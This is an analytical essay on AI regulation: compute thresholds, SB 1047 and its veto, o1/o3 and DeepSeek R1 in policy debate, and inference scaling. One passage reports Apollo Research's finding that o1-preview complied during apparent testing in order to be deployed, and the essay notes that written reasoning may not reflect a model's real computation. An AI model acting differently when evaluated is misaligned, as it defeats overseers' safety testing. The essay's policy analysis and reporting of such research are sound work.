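Developers' voluntary policies were more exact about when to test again. Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy called for new evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run. Effective compute is roughly the training compute a developer would have needed without the latest improvements in method, so it rises when methods improve even if the number of operations does not. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 set the trigger at a twofold increase. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for a test at every sixfold increase.

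Two of the three also set time intervals for repeating evaluations. Anthropic was to repeat its evaluations every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools, and Google DeepMind aimed to do so after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested the same interval for their lightweight reassessments. A schedule can trigger a test even when nobody has trained anything, so it suits changes in scaffolds and prompts better than any measure of compute. But each company could rewrite its promise, and a new technique could spread in the three months between tests.

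### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener, dealt with later modification more explicitly than either of the other rules. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, an early version counted a hazardous capability even if it would appear only after fine-tuning or other post-training changes. The version sent to the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined "post-training modification" as changing a model's capabilities by any means. Its examples included fine-tuning, access to tools or data, the removal of safeguards and combination with other software.

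The bill covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. At Heim and Koessler's rather optimistic price, $100 million would have bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost test could have been the harder one to meet, and falling chip prices would have made it harder every year. A state agency was to update the compute threshold annually from 2027, but the bill adjusted the dollar amount only for inflation.

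Fine-tuning had a separate threshold. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, created a new covered model and took on a developer's duties for it. An earlier version, summarised by the California State Assembly, had the compute threshold but not the cost threshold. The compute threshold is three times the EU's threshold for an entire model. By contrast, fine-tuning with 1% of 10^26 operations would have cost about $700,000 at Heim and Koessler's price.

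Modified copies that fell short of this were mostly "covered model derivatives", for which the original developer had to take reasonable care. These included copies given new tools or combined with other software. The definition also listed fine-tuned copies that stayed within 3 × 10^25 operations and, oddly, cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it left out copies fine-tuned for less, by far the most common kind. The testing duties narrowed this gap because they referred to post-training modifications, a term that covered fine-tuning of any size.

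The duties began before training. A developer had to secure the model against theft and unsafe modification, be able to shut it down, and adopt a written safety protocol that explained how its tests would assess the risks of post-training modifications. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, the developer had to:

- assess whether the model could reasonably cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
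- record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them;
- take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, and to make sure that people could trace the model's actions back to it.

The bill prohibited such use or release if it carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it did not require developers to get a licence or official approval for a model. It gave them up to 30 days after first use or release to send their first statement of compliance to the state's Attorney General. The new Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations and guidance, not individual models. The Attorney General would have enforced the bill through lawsuits. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, summed up most of the required safeguards as having a policy, disclosing it and following it.

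If a covered model improved after release, the developer would have had to re-evaluate its capabilities and safeguards every year, undergo an annual outside audit from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. These duties would have continued after release, although a year is a long interval compared with the three months in Anthropic's policy. The shutdown requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled, so it would not have helped once the weights were public. The bill did not cover a model that had never met its compute and cost tests, however much anyone improved it by fine-tuning or scaffolding. The state could have lowered the compute threshold for all models, but it could not have designated an individual model as covered.

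### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also thought the bill might curtail innovation. The first objection applies to a small model that somebody has cheaply improved, but Newsom did not mention fine-tuning, scaffolds or reasoning models. Nor did he propose extending the same duties to smaller developers.

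He also complained that the bill did not consider whether a system operates in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to basic functions whenever a large model performed them. Heim and Koessler agreed that many AI risks call for rules about use. But such rules help less against the harms SB 1047 targeted, which can come from users outside any regulated sector.

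Newsom also wanted regulation to be based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities are developing, and to keep pace with the technology. The bill provided for annual updates to its compute thresholds, but not until 2027. Newsom remained open to state regulation. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols, and accepted that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing. A year later, the state passed SB 53, a narrower law on frontier models.

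The Center for AI Safety, whose sister group had co-sponsored the bill, reports in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that Wiener called the veto a missed opportunity, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen celebrated it. OpenAI had introduced its o1 model earlier that month, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had cited it in support of the bill.

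## How o1 and o3 were used in policy arguments, 2024–2025

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, seventeen days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Supporters of the bill took the model as evidence that a law was urgent, but Dean Ball, a policy writer who had generally advised against regulating AI models at all, thought it showed that laws of this kind would fail. Nearly everything either side knew about the model came from OpenAI.

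### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that large-scale reinforcement learning taught o1 to produce a long chain of thought before answering. The training made the model better at correcting its mistakes and dropping approaches that were not working. ARC Prize inferred in *OpenAI o1 results* that the pre-training data had stayed fixed and that the new training material consisted of chains of thought that OpenAI could generate in bulk.

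Two charts showed o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. One plotted accuracy against the compute used for training, and the other against the compute used to reason through each problem. Accuracy climbed steadily on both charts, which had logarithmic horizontal axes. If the climb is roughly a straight line, the score follows a + b × log₁₀(C), where C is compute, so every tenfold increase in compute adds about b points. The gains are predictable, but each gain of the same size takes far more compute than the last. If b is 15, for example, going from 40% to 70% takes a hundred times the compute.

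According to OpenAI, the compute on the training chart's axis went into reinforcement learning, though the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge took the chart to show the familiar benefit of more pre-training. The difference matters for regulation because the EU's count of operations includes reinforcement learning done before release, while Heim and Koessler would have left it out. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, drew attention to the other chart. According to the AI policy newsletter Transformer, he said pre-training was no longer the bottleneck because the company could now scale inference compute too. His colleague Miles Brundage added that this had implications for governance and safety.

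The scores below are out of date, but they are the ones people argued about at the time. The percentages are based on one attempt per problem.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (expert-level science) | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contests), percentile among human competitors | 11th | 62nd | 89th |

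Elsewhere in the same announcement, OpenAI gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12%, which barely affects the comparison. Human judges preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks.

Using more computation when answering raised the scores further. On AIME, taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score from 74% to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to pick from 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. OpenAI also gave a version of o1 extra training in programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 213 points under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, which placed it near the middle of the human contestants. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold.

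OpenAI published the results for o1 in September 2024, nearly three months before customers could use it. Until then, customers had only o1-preview, an early version, and o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model. *Test-time compute*, a web history of the subject, dates the full release to 5 December.

### The "medium" rating

In its system card for the September models, OpenAI (2024) rated o1-preview and o1-mini "medium" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that GPT-4o had been rated "low". OpenAI tested mainly for biological risks and found that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It judged that they did not enable non-experts to create one, because that takes hands-on laboratory skill. OpenAI's rules allowed it to deploy any model rated medium or lower once safeguards were in place, so the higher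 rating did not delay the launch.

The card also shows how much test results could change between versions of a model. Given 12 attempts at each task, a near-final o1-preview solved 2.5% of professional-level hacking challenges, and the final version solved 7.3%. The final version did about as well as a version without the extra safety training, so the late changes may have restored an ability that the near-final version had partly lost. When the full o1 came out in December, OpenAI again relied on tests of a near-final version, which it judged still covered the later post-training changes.

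METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, had access to o1-preview for less than a week. On METR's tasks, the model did worse than public models with a basic scaffold, but with a scaffold adapted to it, it roughly matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model METR had tested. METR said it could not confidently put an upper limit on what the new models could do, and thought that more inference compute or a little fine-tuning would improve the results.

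Later models are far more capable than o1 and o3. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI's 2026 models are stronger still.

### Bengio's case for a law

A month before o1 appeared, Yoshua Bengio (2024) backed SB 1047 in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. He called the bill a bare minimum and argued that society does not let drug or aircraft makers judge the safety of their own products. He also praised its restriction to models that cost over $100 million to train, which would spare startups.

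After o1-preview was released, Yoshua Bengio said legislation like SB 1047 was urgent, according to Benzinga's *ChatGPT creator OpenAI says its latest models pose bioweapons creation risk*. Business Insider's *AI 'godfather' says OpenAI's new model may be able to deceive* (2024) reported that he also thought the model might be able to deceive people and so needed "much stronger safety tests". The o1 system card gave some support for this concern. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, put o1-preview in artificial settings where its assigned goal conflicted with its developers' goals. In some runs the model complied during what looked like testing, and wrote in its chain of thought that it was doing so in order to be deployed. Apollo did not believe that the model could cause catastrophic harm this way, but if a model behaves differently when tested, all its other safety results are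 less reliable.

Bengio's argument starts from the higher risk rating, which meant that a new training method had moved a model closer to giving real help with a biological weapon. Only the developer's voluntary policy determined the response, and the next model would probably be more capable. Bengio therefore argued that the law should require testing and precautions before a dangerous model arrives. This is the capability-surprise argument of 2023, with reinforcement learning in place of a larger pre-training run. By October, Bengio (2024) was suggesting in *National and International Security in an AGI Context* that AI with "internal deliberation" might put the field on the brink of human-level reasoning.

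The Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks directs, read the rating in much the same way. Its newsletter said that "medium" triggered none of OpenAI's procedural commitments but could mean that "high" was not far off, especially for chemical and biological risk. The same issue covered both o1 and the veto but made no explicit argument linking them. Nine months later, OpenAI's head of safety systems told Axios that he expected some successors of o3 to reach the high level (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025).

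In the week of the o1 release, Transformer reported that more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill, arguing that companies could feasibly test their most powerful models for severe harms.

However, SB 1047 might not have covered o1. OpenAI had not published the model's training compute or cost, and Ball doubted that either September model reached 10^26 operations. If he was right, the bill's testing duties would not have applied to the model its supporters were citing, and the cost limit Bengio had praised might also have excluded it. Supporters could still reply that OpenAI would soon use the same method on larger models, which the bill would cover.

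### Ball's case against thresholds

Ball published *An Extraordinary Alien* in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, the week after o1's release. He argued that most regulation of AI models rested on two assumptions: that developers could make a model much more capable only by making it bigger, and that training compute determines what a model can do. He thought o1 refuted the first assumption and complicated the second.

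His best evidence was o1-mini. It was so fast and cheap that he suspected it might be small enough to run on consumer hardware, yet it beat GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama model on AIME. A later model of that size might have dangerous programming skills and still fall below every proposed threshold. Its danger would also depend on how much compute users let it use for reasoning, which counts of training operations don't include.

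Ball argued that one alternative, regulating a broader range of models, would harm competitiveness and digital freedom. Another, policing inference, would require a government to monitor all use of language models, or make developers and cloud companies do so, and he expected this to drive much AI use out of the government's view. Meanwhile, researchers elsewhere would learn OpenAI's method. He therefore wanted the law to govern what people do with AI. He also wanted society to build defences, such as technical standards and public infrastructure for combating deepfakes.

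The argument is stronger about model size than about training compute. OpenAI's chart shows o1 improving as the company used more compute for reinforcement learning, and a regulator can count the operations involved. The philosopher Toby Ord later worked out in detail how compute used for thinking affects a threshold. Ball also noted that the EU could classify a model as a systemic risk by other means. He expected the largest companies to apply the new method to bigger models and perhaps stay ahead, which is the situation where a training-compute threshold works best. His alternatives do not include a duty on the developer as a whole, which would not require a perfect measure of each model or surveillance of its users.

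Ball and Bengio reached different conclusions, but both thought o1 was a real advance, and Ball accepted that future models carry legitimate risks that may require some government action. They disagreed about who would control the dangerous capabilities. Bengio's argument depends on a few companies staying ahead long enough for their tests and safeguards to make a difference, and a legislature can identify and bind those companies. Ball thought the method would soon reach developers whom no American regulator could see, and he predicted a similar model from a Chinese company "within a few months, and perhaps sooner".

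### o3 and DeepSeek R1

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it then. In September, Ball had observed that the o1 models made no notable progress on ARC Prize's puzzles, which test reasoning about unfamiliar patterns. ARC Prize now reported that o3 had solved 75.7% of them on a limited budget and 87.5% with about 170 times as much compute, a gain of roughly five percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. The higher-compute setting cost more than $1,000 per puzzle, so the 87.5% score showed what the method could achieve at a price few users would pay.

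The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) came out the following month. Bengio chaired it, and 30 governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD had nominated its advisory panel. The main text was finished before OpenAI announced o3, so Bengio added a note. He described the puzzle result as a breakthrough that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought out of reach. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the report's risk assessments were written. He also cautioned that nobody yet had evidence about o3's real-world effects.

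The report called the resulting choice the "evidence dilemma," and the term soon reached lawmakers. According to slides on the California State Assembly's website, early action on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting could leave society unprepared. The slides also list agents and reinforcement learning among the more dangerous AI methods, which would sort models by how developers build them, regardless of size.

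The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview. R1 roughly matched o1 on mathematics and programming benchmarks, and DeepSeek published both the weights and a description of its method. R1 was built on the company's V3 model, which uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. R1 remained below the threshold unless the later training tripled that total.

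The debate over R1 in Washington was mainly about competition. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry, and commentators argued over whether chip export controls were working. In the dispute over thresholds, R1 was good evidence that Ball had been right about how quickly the method would spread, and that a strong reasoning model could stay under a legal threshold.

R1 was weaker evidence against regulating developers. It had matched a model that OpenAI rated only "medium" risk, and OpenAI had announced a stronger one a month before R1 appeared. The leading company still reached each level of capability some months before the others. In that time, governments could learn from tests of its model what others would soon be able to build, and OpenAI's system card described the biological finding as a possible leading indicator. The short interval also strengthens Bengio's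 case for urgency, because nobody can recall weights once a follower has published them.

### How much of a surprise o1 was

Researchers had published much of what went into o1 well before September 2024. The step-by-step verifier in Davidson and colleagues' survey dates from May 2023. According to *Test-time compute*, the verifier raised a GPT-4 model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to 78.2% by choosing the best of many answers. The full o1 later scored 94.8% with one answer. Many leading laboratories had long wanted to combine language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, according to Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*.

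Before o1, outsiders had no public measurement of how much a general-purpose model would gain from such training. Ball wrote that people had long expected extra thinking time to help, but nobody had publicly shown by how much. *o1 a technical primer* compares the new curves with the older scaling laws. Developers could use the older laws to estimate how much a model's predictions would improve with more training compute, and the o1 curves to estimate how much o1's decisions would improve with more compute at the time of use.

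Some people had also foreseen the consequences for policy. Ball claimed to have predicted, in general terms, that compute thresholds would fail, and Heim and Koessler had allowed for the possibility that they would gradually become less useful. None of them had said when a reasoning model would arrive or how large the improvement would be, and even Bengio had not expected the o3 puzzle result so soon.

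OpenAI's staff, by contrast, could watch the scores rise during training. The company gave outside red-teamers early versions of o1 from the beginning of August 2024. California's legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of that month, about two weeks before the public learned what the model could do. Better forecasts might have helped the legislators a little, but OpenAI already had test results it could have shown them.

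## What inference compute does to a training-compute threshold

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations does not count the computation users later spend running a model, even if the model reasons for an hour before each answer. The philosopher Toby Ord examined the consequences in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), published about three weeks after DeepSeek released R1. At the time, unnamed employees of leading companies were telling reporters that pre-training far beyond the size of GPT-4 had brought only modest gains, possibly because good training data was running out. Ord asked what would happen if companies put their growing computing budgets into inference instead. His answer depended on whether they used the extra inference compute to serve users or to train the next model.

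### Inference for users and inference inside training

Suppose first that pre-training stays near the GPT-4 level and new capability comes from models thinking longer when they are used. The chips that trained a model can then run many copies of it, millions according to Anthropic's Dario Amodei. If each copy needs 100 times as much inference compute, the same chips can run only 1% as many, so a new model has less effect on the world in its first days. Each answer also costs more. The first systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people do, which would give researchers and governments time to study the systems before wide use became profitable.

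Someone who downloads a model's weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference. The Forethought essay therefore concluded that open-weight models would become less useful and less dangerous, and that a thief would gain less by stealing a company's weights. It also predicted that governments would find it harder to track frontier models by monitoring the largest data centres, because operators can spread inference over many sites.

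A training-compute threshold can miss models that become more capable with extra inference compute. Ord gave the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that performs like one trained with 10^27 when given 10,000 times the inference compute. He noted that inference techniques often reach a plateau, after which extra compute doesn't help, but he expected companies to keep raising that plateau. His evidence was that OpenAI's o3 had used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. But these are two different models, so the comparison does not show that either could benefit from a 10,000-fold increase.

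Developers can also spend inference compute during training. A developer has a model reason at length about many problems, keeps the best results and trains a new model to produce them directly. This works best where a computer can check the results. The developer can then give the new model extra inference compute and train a third model on its output. Repeating this cycle is called iterated distillation and amplification.

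Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. In each round, the program played 25,000 games against itself, using its network to guide a search through possible moves. The developers then trained the network to predict what the search had found. After 40 days and 29 million games, the program had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, the latter being about the level of a human professional. Ord did not know whether the process would work for language models. It might stop helping after a few rounds, or need a larger model each time.

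If it did work, the effects would be almost the opposite of those of using more inference compute at the time of use. The capability would be in the weights, so anyone who stole or downloaded them would get all of it. A company could run as many copies as before, provided the model had not grown. The compute would count towards the EU's threshold, because the law includes the generation of training data. But Ord pointed out that the law requires oversight only once a company puts the model on the EU market, so a company could go through several rounds of improvement before anyone outside it knew. He thought it would be very valuable to require companies to disclose what their current models can do and what improvements they plan soon.

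### A model below the line, with 100 times the inference compute

Consider a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, slightly fewer than DeepSeek used to pre-train the model behind R1. Somebody runs it with 100 times its usual inference compute. Whether it now performs like a model above 10^25 depends on how much training compute the extra inference can replace. The Forethought essay gives a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

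effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A hundredfold increase is two orders of magnitude, which the rule converts to 1.4 orders of magnitude of training, or a factor of about 25. The model performs like one trained with 7.5 × 10^25 operations, well above the line. At this rate, any model trained with more than about 4 × 10^23 operations would cross it. (For Ord's own example, the rule gives about 6 × 10^26, which he evidently rounded up to 10^27.)

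The 0.7 is a convenient middle value. Ord's sources suggested that ten times the inference compute often does as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute. One of those sources, *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), compared several ways of trading one kind of compute for the other before reasoning models existed. A later estimate comes from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), which grouped published benchmark runs, many of them from reasoning models, by training compute and the number of tokens the models produced. The table applies each rate to the same model.

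| Source of the rate | Training compute that 100 times the inference can replace | The model performs like one trained with |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's rule of thumb | 25 times | 7.5 × 10^25 |
| Ord's range | 10 to 100 times | 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, one technique on most language tasks | about 10 times | 3 × 10^25 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, difficult science questions | 27 to 53 times | 8 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 |

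The model exceeds the threshold at every exchange rate, by a factor of 3 to 30. This result is less certain than it looks, because the exchange rate varies so much by task. Villalobos and Atkinson excluded tasks that need specific factual knowledge from their general estimate. They thought a millionfold increase in inference compute could replace a thousandfold increase in training compute when a computer can easily check the answers, as with a program that must pass a set of tests. For tasks whose answers are hard to check, the gains stopped at about 28 times the inference compute, so most of a hundredfold increase would be wasted. In the board game Hex, extra inference compute could no longer replace training compute as the program approached perfect play.

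Ruiloba Portilla's figures come from models closer to those that regulators worry about now. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the science test, models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. He puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but his token counts differ by a factor of only 14. The table covers both factors. He relied on estimates of training compute because developers of closed models rarely disclose it. Each group also mixes models released at different times. The measurement covers only a tenfold difference in training compute, and the calculation extends it to a larger one.

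All these rates compare a model given extra inference compute with a better-trained model given the ordinary amount. If the better-trained model also gets 100 times as much inference compute, it will usually perform better again. The example therefore shows that a model below the threshold can perform like some models above it, but not that it can match the best of them.

Who can afford the extra compute also matters. In a rough calculation for models of GPT-4's generation, Ord assumed 10^13 training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. A hundredfold increase in inference compute would raise that to 100,000 tokens per answer, and about 100 million such answers would use as much compute as pre-training. The added expense would be significant for a company that gives every customer this much compute, but very small for a person asking five dangerous questions.

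### What Ord changed in October 2025

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a version of the essay for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, drew milder conclusions about thresholds. In February, Ord had listed "breaking" them among the effects of inference at the time of use, but by October he wrote only that it would "complicate" them. He now argued that a looser link between training compute and dangerous capability was no reason to abandon thresholds, since heavily trained models also benefit from extra inference and the most capable models would probably still be those that used a lot of compute. He added that no company had yet been seen to succeed with iterated distillation and amplification on language models, which was a reason to doubt how useful it would be.

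The October version says that inference scaling would only "somewhat" reduce the risks of open weights, and it adds an exception in which the risks increase. A person who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon needs high performance on a small number of tasks and can pay for the inference, so more models become good enough for that person, including downloaded and stolen ones. The earlier conclusion still makes sense for somebody who wants to run a model for millions of users, but frontier regulation is mostly concerned with people who need a model for only a few tasks.

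Later results give some support to this exception. In *Position* (2026), Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and GovAI report that a new inference technique let a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 match larger reasoning models such as o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, the generally better model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Goemans and colleagues think that rules for individual models depend largely on closed models keeping a lead over open-weight ones, whose safeguards are harder to maintain. If extra inference closes the gap, a malicious user can use an open-weight model instead of getting around a closed model's safeguards. But both results are benchmark scores, and neither measures how much a model would help someone make a weapon.

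### More developers and less predictable methods

A threshold is easier to administer when only a few companies can afford to cross it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, considered what would happen if more companies could. The "pretraining frontier" is his term for the highest level of capability that developers can reach by scaling up pre-training alone. If the leaders got stuck there, others would catch up. The leaders would need to buy fewer of the scarce chips suited to large training runs, chips would keep improving, and the cost of reaching the frontier would fall. Some of the leaders' researchers might also leave to start companies.

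Further progress would then depend more on research ideas. A regulator who knows the size of a pre-training run can predict roughly how much better the model will get, but nobody can predict from a budget what a new training method will achieve. More developers, some of them unknown to the authorities, would be trying such methods. Surprises would therefore be more likely, and it would be harder to use a compute threshold to identify where they will come from.

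Caputo thought the largest companies might still keep their lead, because reasoning models and machine-generated training data both reward companies with a lot of computing power. If the field did spread out, he wanted regulators to follow the few promising lines of research, which would be fewer than the companies. He also wanted governments to build enough expertise to test many more models. He thought restricting the spread of ideas would probably fail, and cited R1 as an example of how fast outsiders can work out a method.

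For the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, put the problem in terms of three gaps in current rules and proposed a reform for each:

- **Threshold decoupling.** A developer can pair a model trained below the threshold with long reasoning and reach the level of frontier models outside the stricter rules. Developers should declare the largest reasoning budget that a customer can set for each call to the model, and back the declaration with signed specifications and logs.
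- **Evaluation staleness.** A safety test at one inference budget does not describe a model that somebody later runs at a higher one. Testers should look for dangerous capabilities at several budgets, up to the maximum that customers will be able to use.
- **Reasoning opacity.** Outside auditors cannot see the hidden reasoning of closed models, and reasoning that they can see may not reflect what actually produced the answer. Developers should log full reasoning traces in high-risk uses and let auditors read them on request.

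R1 is the paper's example of decoupling, but its performance comes from reinforcement learning, which changed its weights, as well as from inference.

Caparelli Piochi also argues that agents widen all three gaps, since one task can involve hundreds of model calls, and that total inference compute can far exceed training compute. The second claim can be true of a popular agent's whole workload, but a single task will use far less compute than training did. On Ord's rough figures, 500 calls of 100,000 tokens each come to 5 × 10^7 tokens, a tiny fraction of the 10^13 used in training.

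The first two reforms are practical for models that customers reach through a developer's servers, and neither needs a scientific breakthrough. Nobody can enforce a maximum budget on downloaded weights, so Caparelli Piochi asks only for disclosure in the documentation of open models. The reforms do not cover small models distilled from larger ones. The value of the logs depends on whether a model's written reasoning can be made faithful to its computation, which researchers have not settled.

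### In defence of thresholds

The easiest defence of a training-compute threshold is that it does not have to measure danger. Heim and Koessler wanted it only as an initial filter, with capability tests to follow. A filter can still work if it flags some harmless models, though these will be tested unnecessarily. It fails when a dangerous model stays below the threshold, so its usefulness depends on how often extra inference compute will cause that.

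Ruiloba Portilla found reasons to think it will happen less often than Ord feared. On four benchmarks, each extra token helped less as the token count rose, and scores eventually stopped improving. This was true of models from every half-year he looked at. With the same number of tokens, models with more training compute scored higher. He also compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model had used about nine times as much training compute, and it gained about five times as much from additional tokens on a benchmark of scientific programming. The smaller model gained more on another benchmark, tau2-bench. On at least some hard tasks, then, longer thinking is a poor substitute for more training.

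He did this work in a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose technical governance team wants an international agreement banning training runs above 10^24 operations, so he had an interest in whether thresholds can survive. But he also reports trends that count against thresholds. The number of tokens at which scores peak has generally been growing. The cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks fell by a median factor of 73 a year, although other ways of averaging the same data gave factors from 27 to 32,000. At the median rate, a result that costs 100 times the normal amount today would cost the normal amount in about 13 months. His data also leave out generating many answers and filtering them, the method of using inference compute that Villalobos and Atkinson had found to give the largest gains.

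Reinforcement learning also needs a lot of compute. According to Ord, xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it developed Grok 4. That put post-training alone at roughly 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Ord thought Grok 4 had not improved much for all this compute, perhaps because reinforcement learning uses it so inefficiently. If that is right, companies that rely on reinforcement learning to stay ahead will keep exceeding the threshold by a wide margin.

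A training-compute threshold therefore still identifies the companies most likely to reach a new dangerous capability first. It is much less reliable as a sign that the models below it are safe, especially a year or two after the leaders reach a given level, because followers such as R1 can catch up while staying below the threshold.

### Repairs

Lawmakers can count more of the compute that goes into a model, as Recital 111 of the EU's law and California's SB 53 already do. The EU's law appeared to Caputo to count only pre-training, but *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concludes that fine-tuning likely counts too, and that the US executive order left the matter unclear. A broad count covers a training run like Grok 4's but not the 100-fold increase in the example, because users consume that compute after release.

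When one company modifies another's model, a regulator also has to decide who is responsible for the result. Under an indicative rule in the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, the threshold is 10^24 operations. SB 1047 would instead have set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning.

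The one-third rule exempts the thousands of companies that adapt models for their own use. It also exempts nearly every enhancement that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, because fine-tuning at 1% of the original compute is about 33 times too small to trigger it. A new scaffold or a longer thinking time involves no training, so it cannot trigger the rule. The rule is a sensible way to assign paperwork after a major retraining, but a poor way to detect capability gains.

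Ord mentions adding a lower threshold for models whose post-training lets them make good use of long reasoning. The rules might cover these models from 10^24 operations and all others from 10^26. The model in the example would then be covered if it had received such training. The boundary would be less clear, however, because someone would have to decide which post-training qualifies. Many more developers would also have to ask whether the lower threshold applies to them.

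Counting inference compute is harder. In his February essay, Ord objected that thresholds are meant to regulate dangerous objects, and that a count that included inference would depend on how each person used the object. Caputo suggested that cloud companies could report customers whose inference compute passed some level above the total used to train the model, unless the customer was authorised or trusted. But this would miss the person with five questions, who needs far less compute. It would also require cloud companies to find out what customers were doing, which Caputo acknowledged was more intrusive than watching for large training runs.

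The remaining option is for regulators to test what a model can do with a generous inference budget and apply the stricter rules if it does well enough, whatever its training compute. Ord notes that the EU's law allows this, because the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities, but that SB 53 does not. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to consider inference compute when they assess risk.

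Such a trigger covers the model in the example, provided somebody tests it. With thousands of models in circulation, the authorities have to choose which to examine. Caputo expected the EU's AI Office, with its limited staff, to rely on the 10^25 threshold for that choice more than the wording of the law implies. If so, a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations could go untested even though the Commission can designate it.

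## Whether testing before release can anticipate later gains

Testing a model with a generous inference budget captures the gains from longer reasoning, but later users may add capability through better scaffolds, fine-tuning and techniques not yet invented. The more capability people can add after the test, the stronger the case for caution but the less a single test proves, which creates a dilemma for the revised capability-surprise argument.

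Suppose a model scores m on a test of a dangerous skill, and the danger begins at a score of T. Later improvements will add an unknown gain, g, so the model stays safe only while m + g is below T. The regulator can't observe g in advance, so it picks a safety buffer, b, and clears the model if m + b is below T. If T is 60 and b is 10, the regulator will clear a model that scores 45, and a later gain of 20 will raise that model to 65, past the danger point. A buffer of 30 would have prevented the mistake, but it would also have held back every model scoring 30 or more, including those that would never have become dangerous. Once the plausible gain is as large as T, a buffer that covers it holds back every model, whatever its score.

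### Two conclusions about mandatory tests

Supporters of mandatory testing can treat a large g as a reason to demand better tests. A careless test now misses more than it used to, and a developer who wants to release a model has little incentive to search hard for reasons not to. A law could require strong elicitation, a stated buffer and repeat tests. *Safety Cases*, a 2024 paper on how developers might justify releasing a system, comes close to this position in discussing the "inability argument", the claim that a system is safe because it cannot do the harm in question. This argument is difficult to make even for a weak model such as GPT-2, which is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because better scaffolds might one day make seemingly harmless systems dangerous. *Safety Cases* concludes that developers must demonstrate a large margin of safety, and rates the argument as potentially strong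 if they do. It predicts that the argument will fail for much more capable systems, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too.

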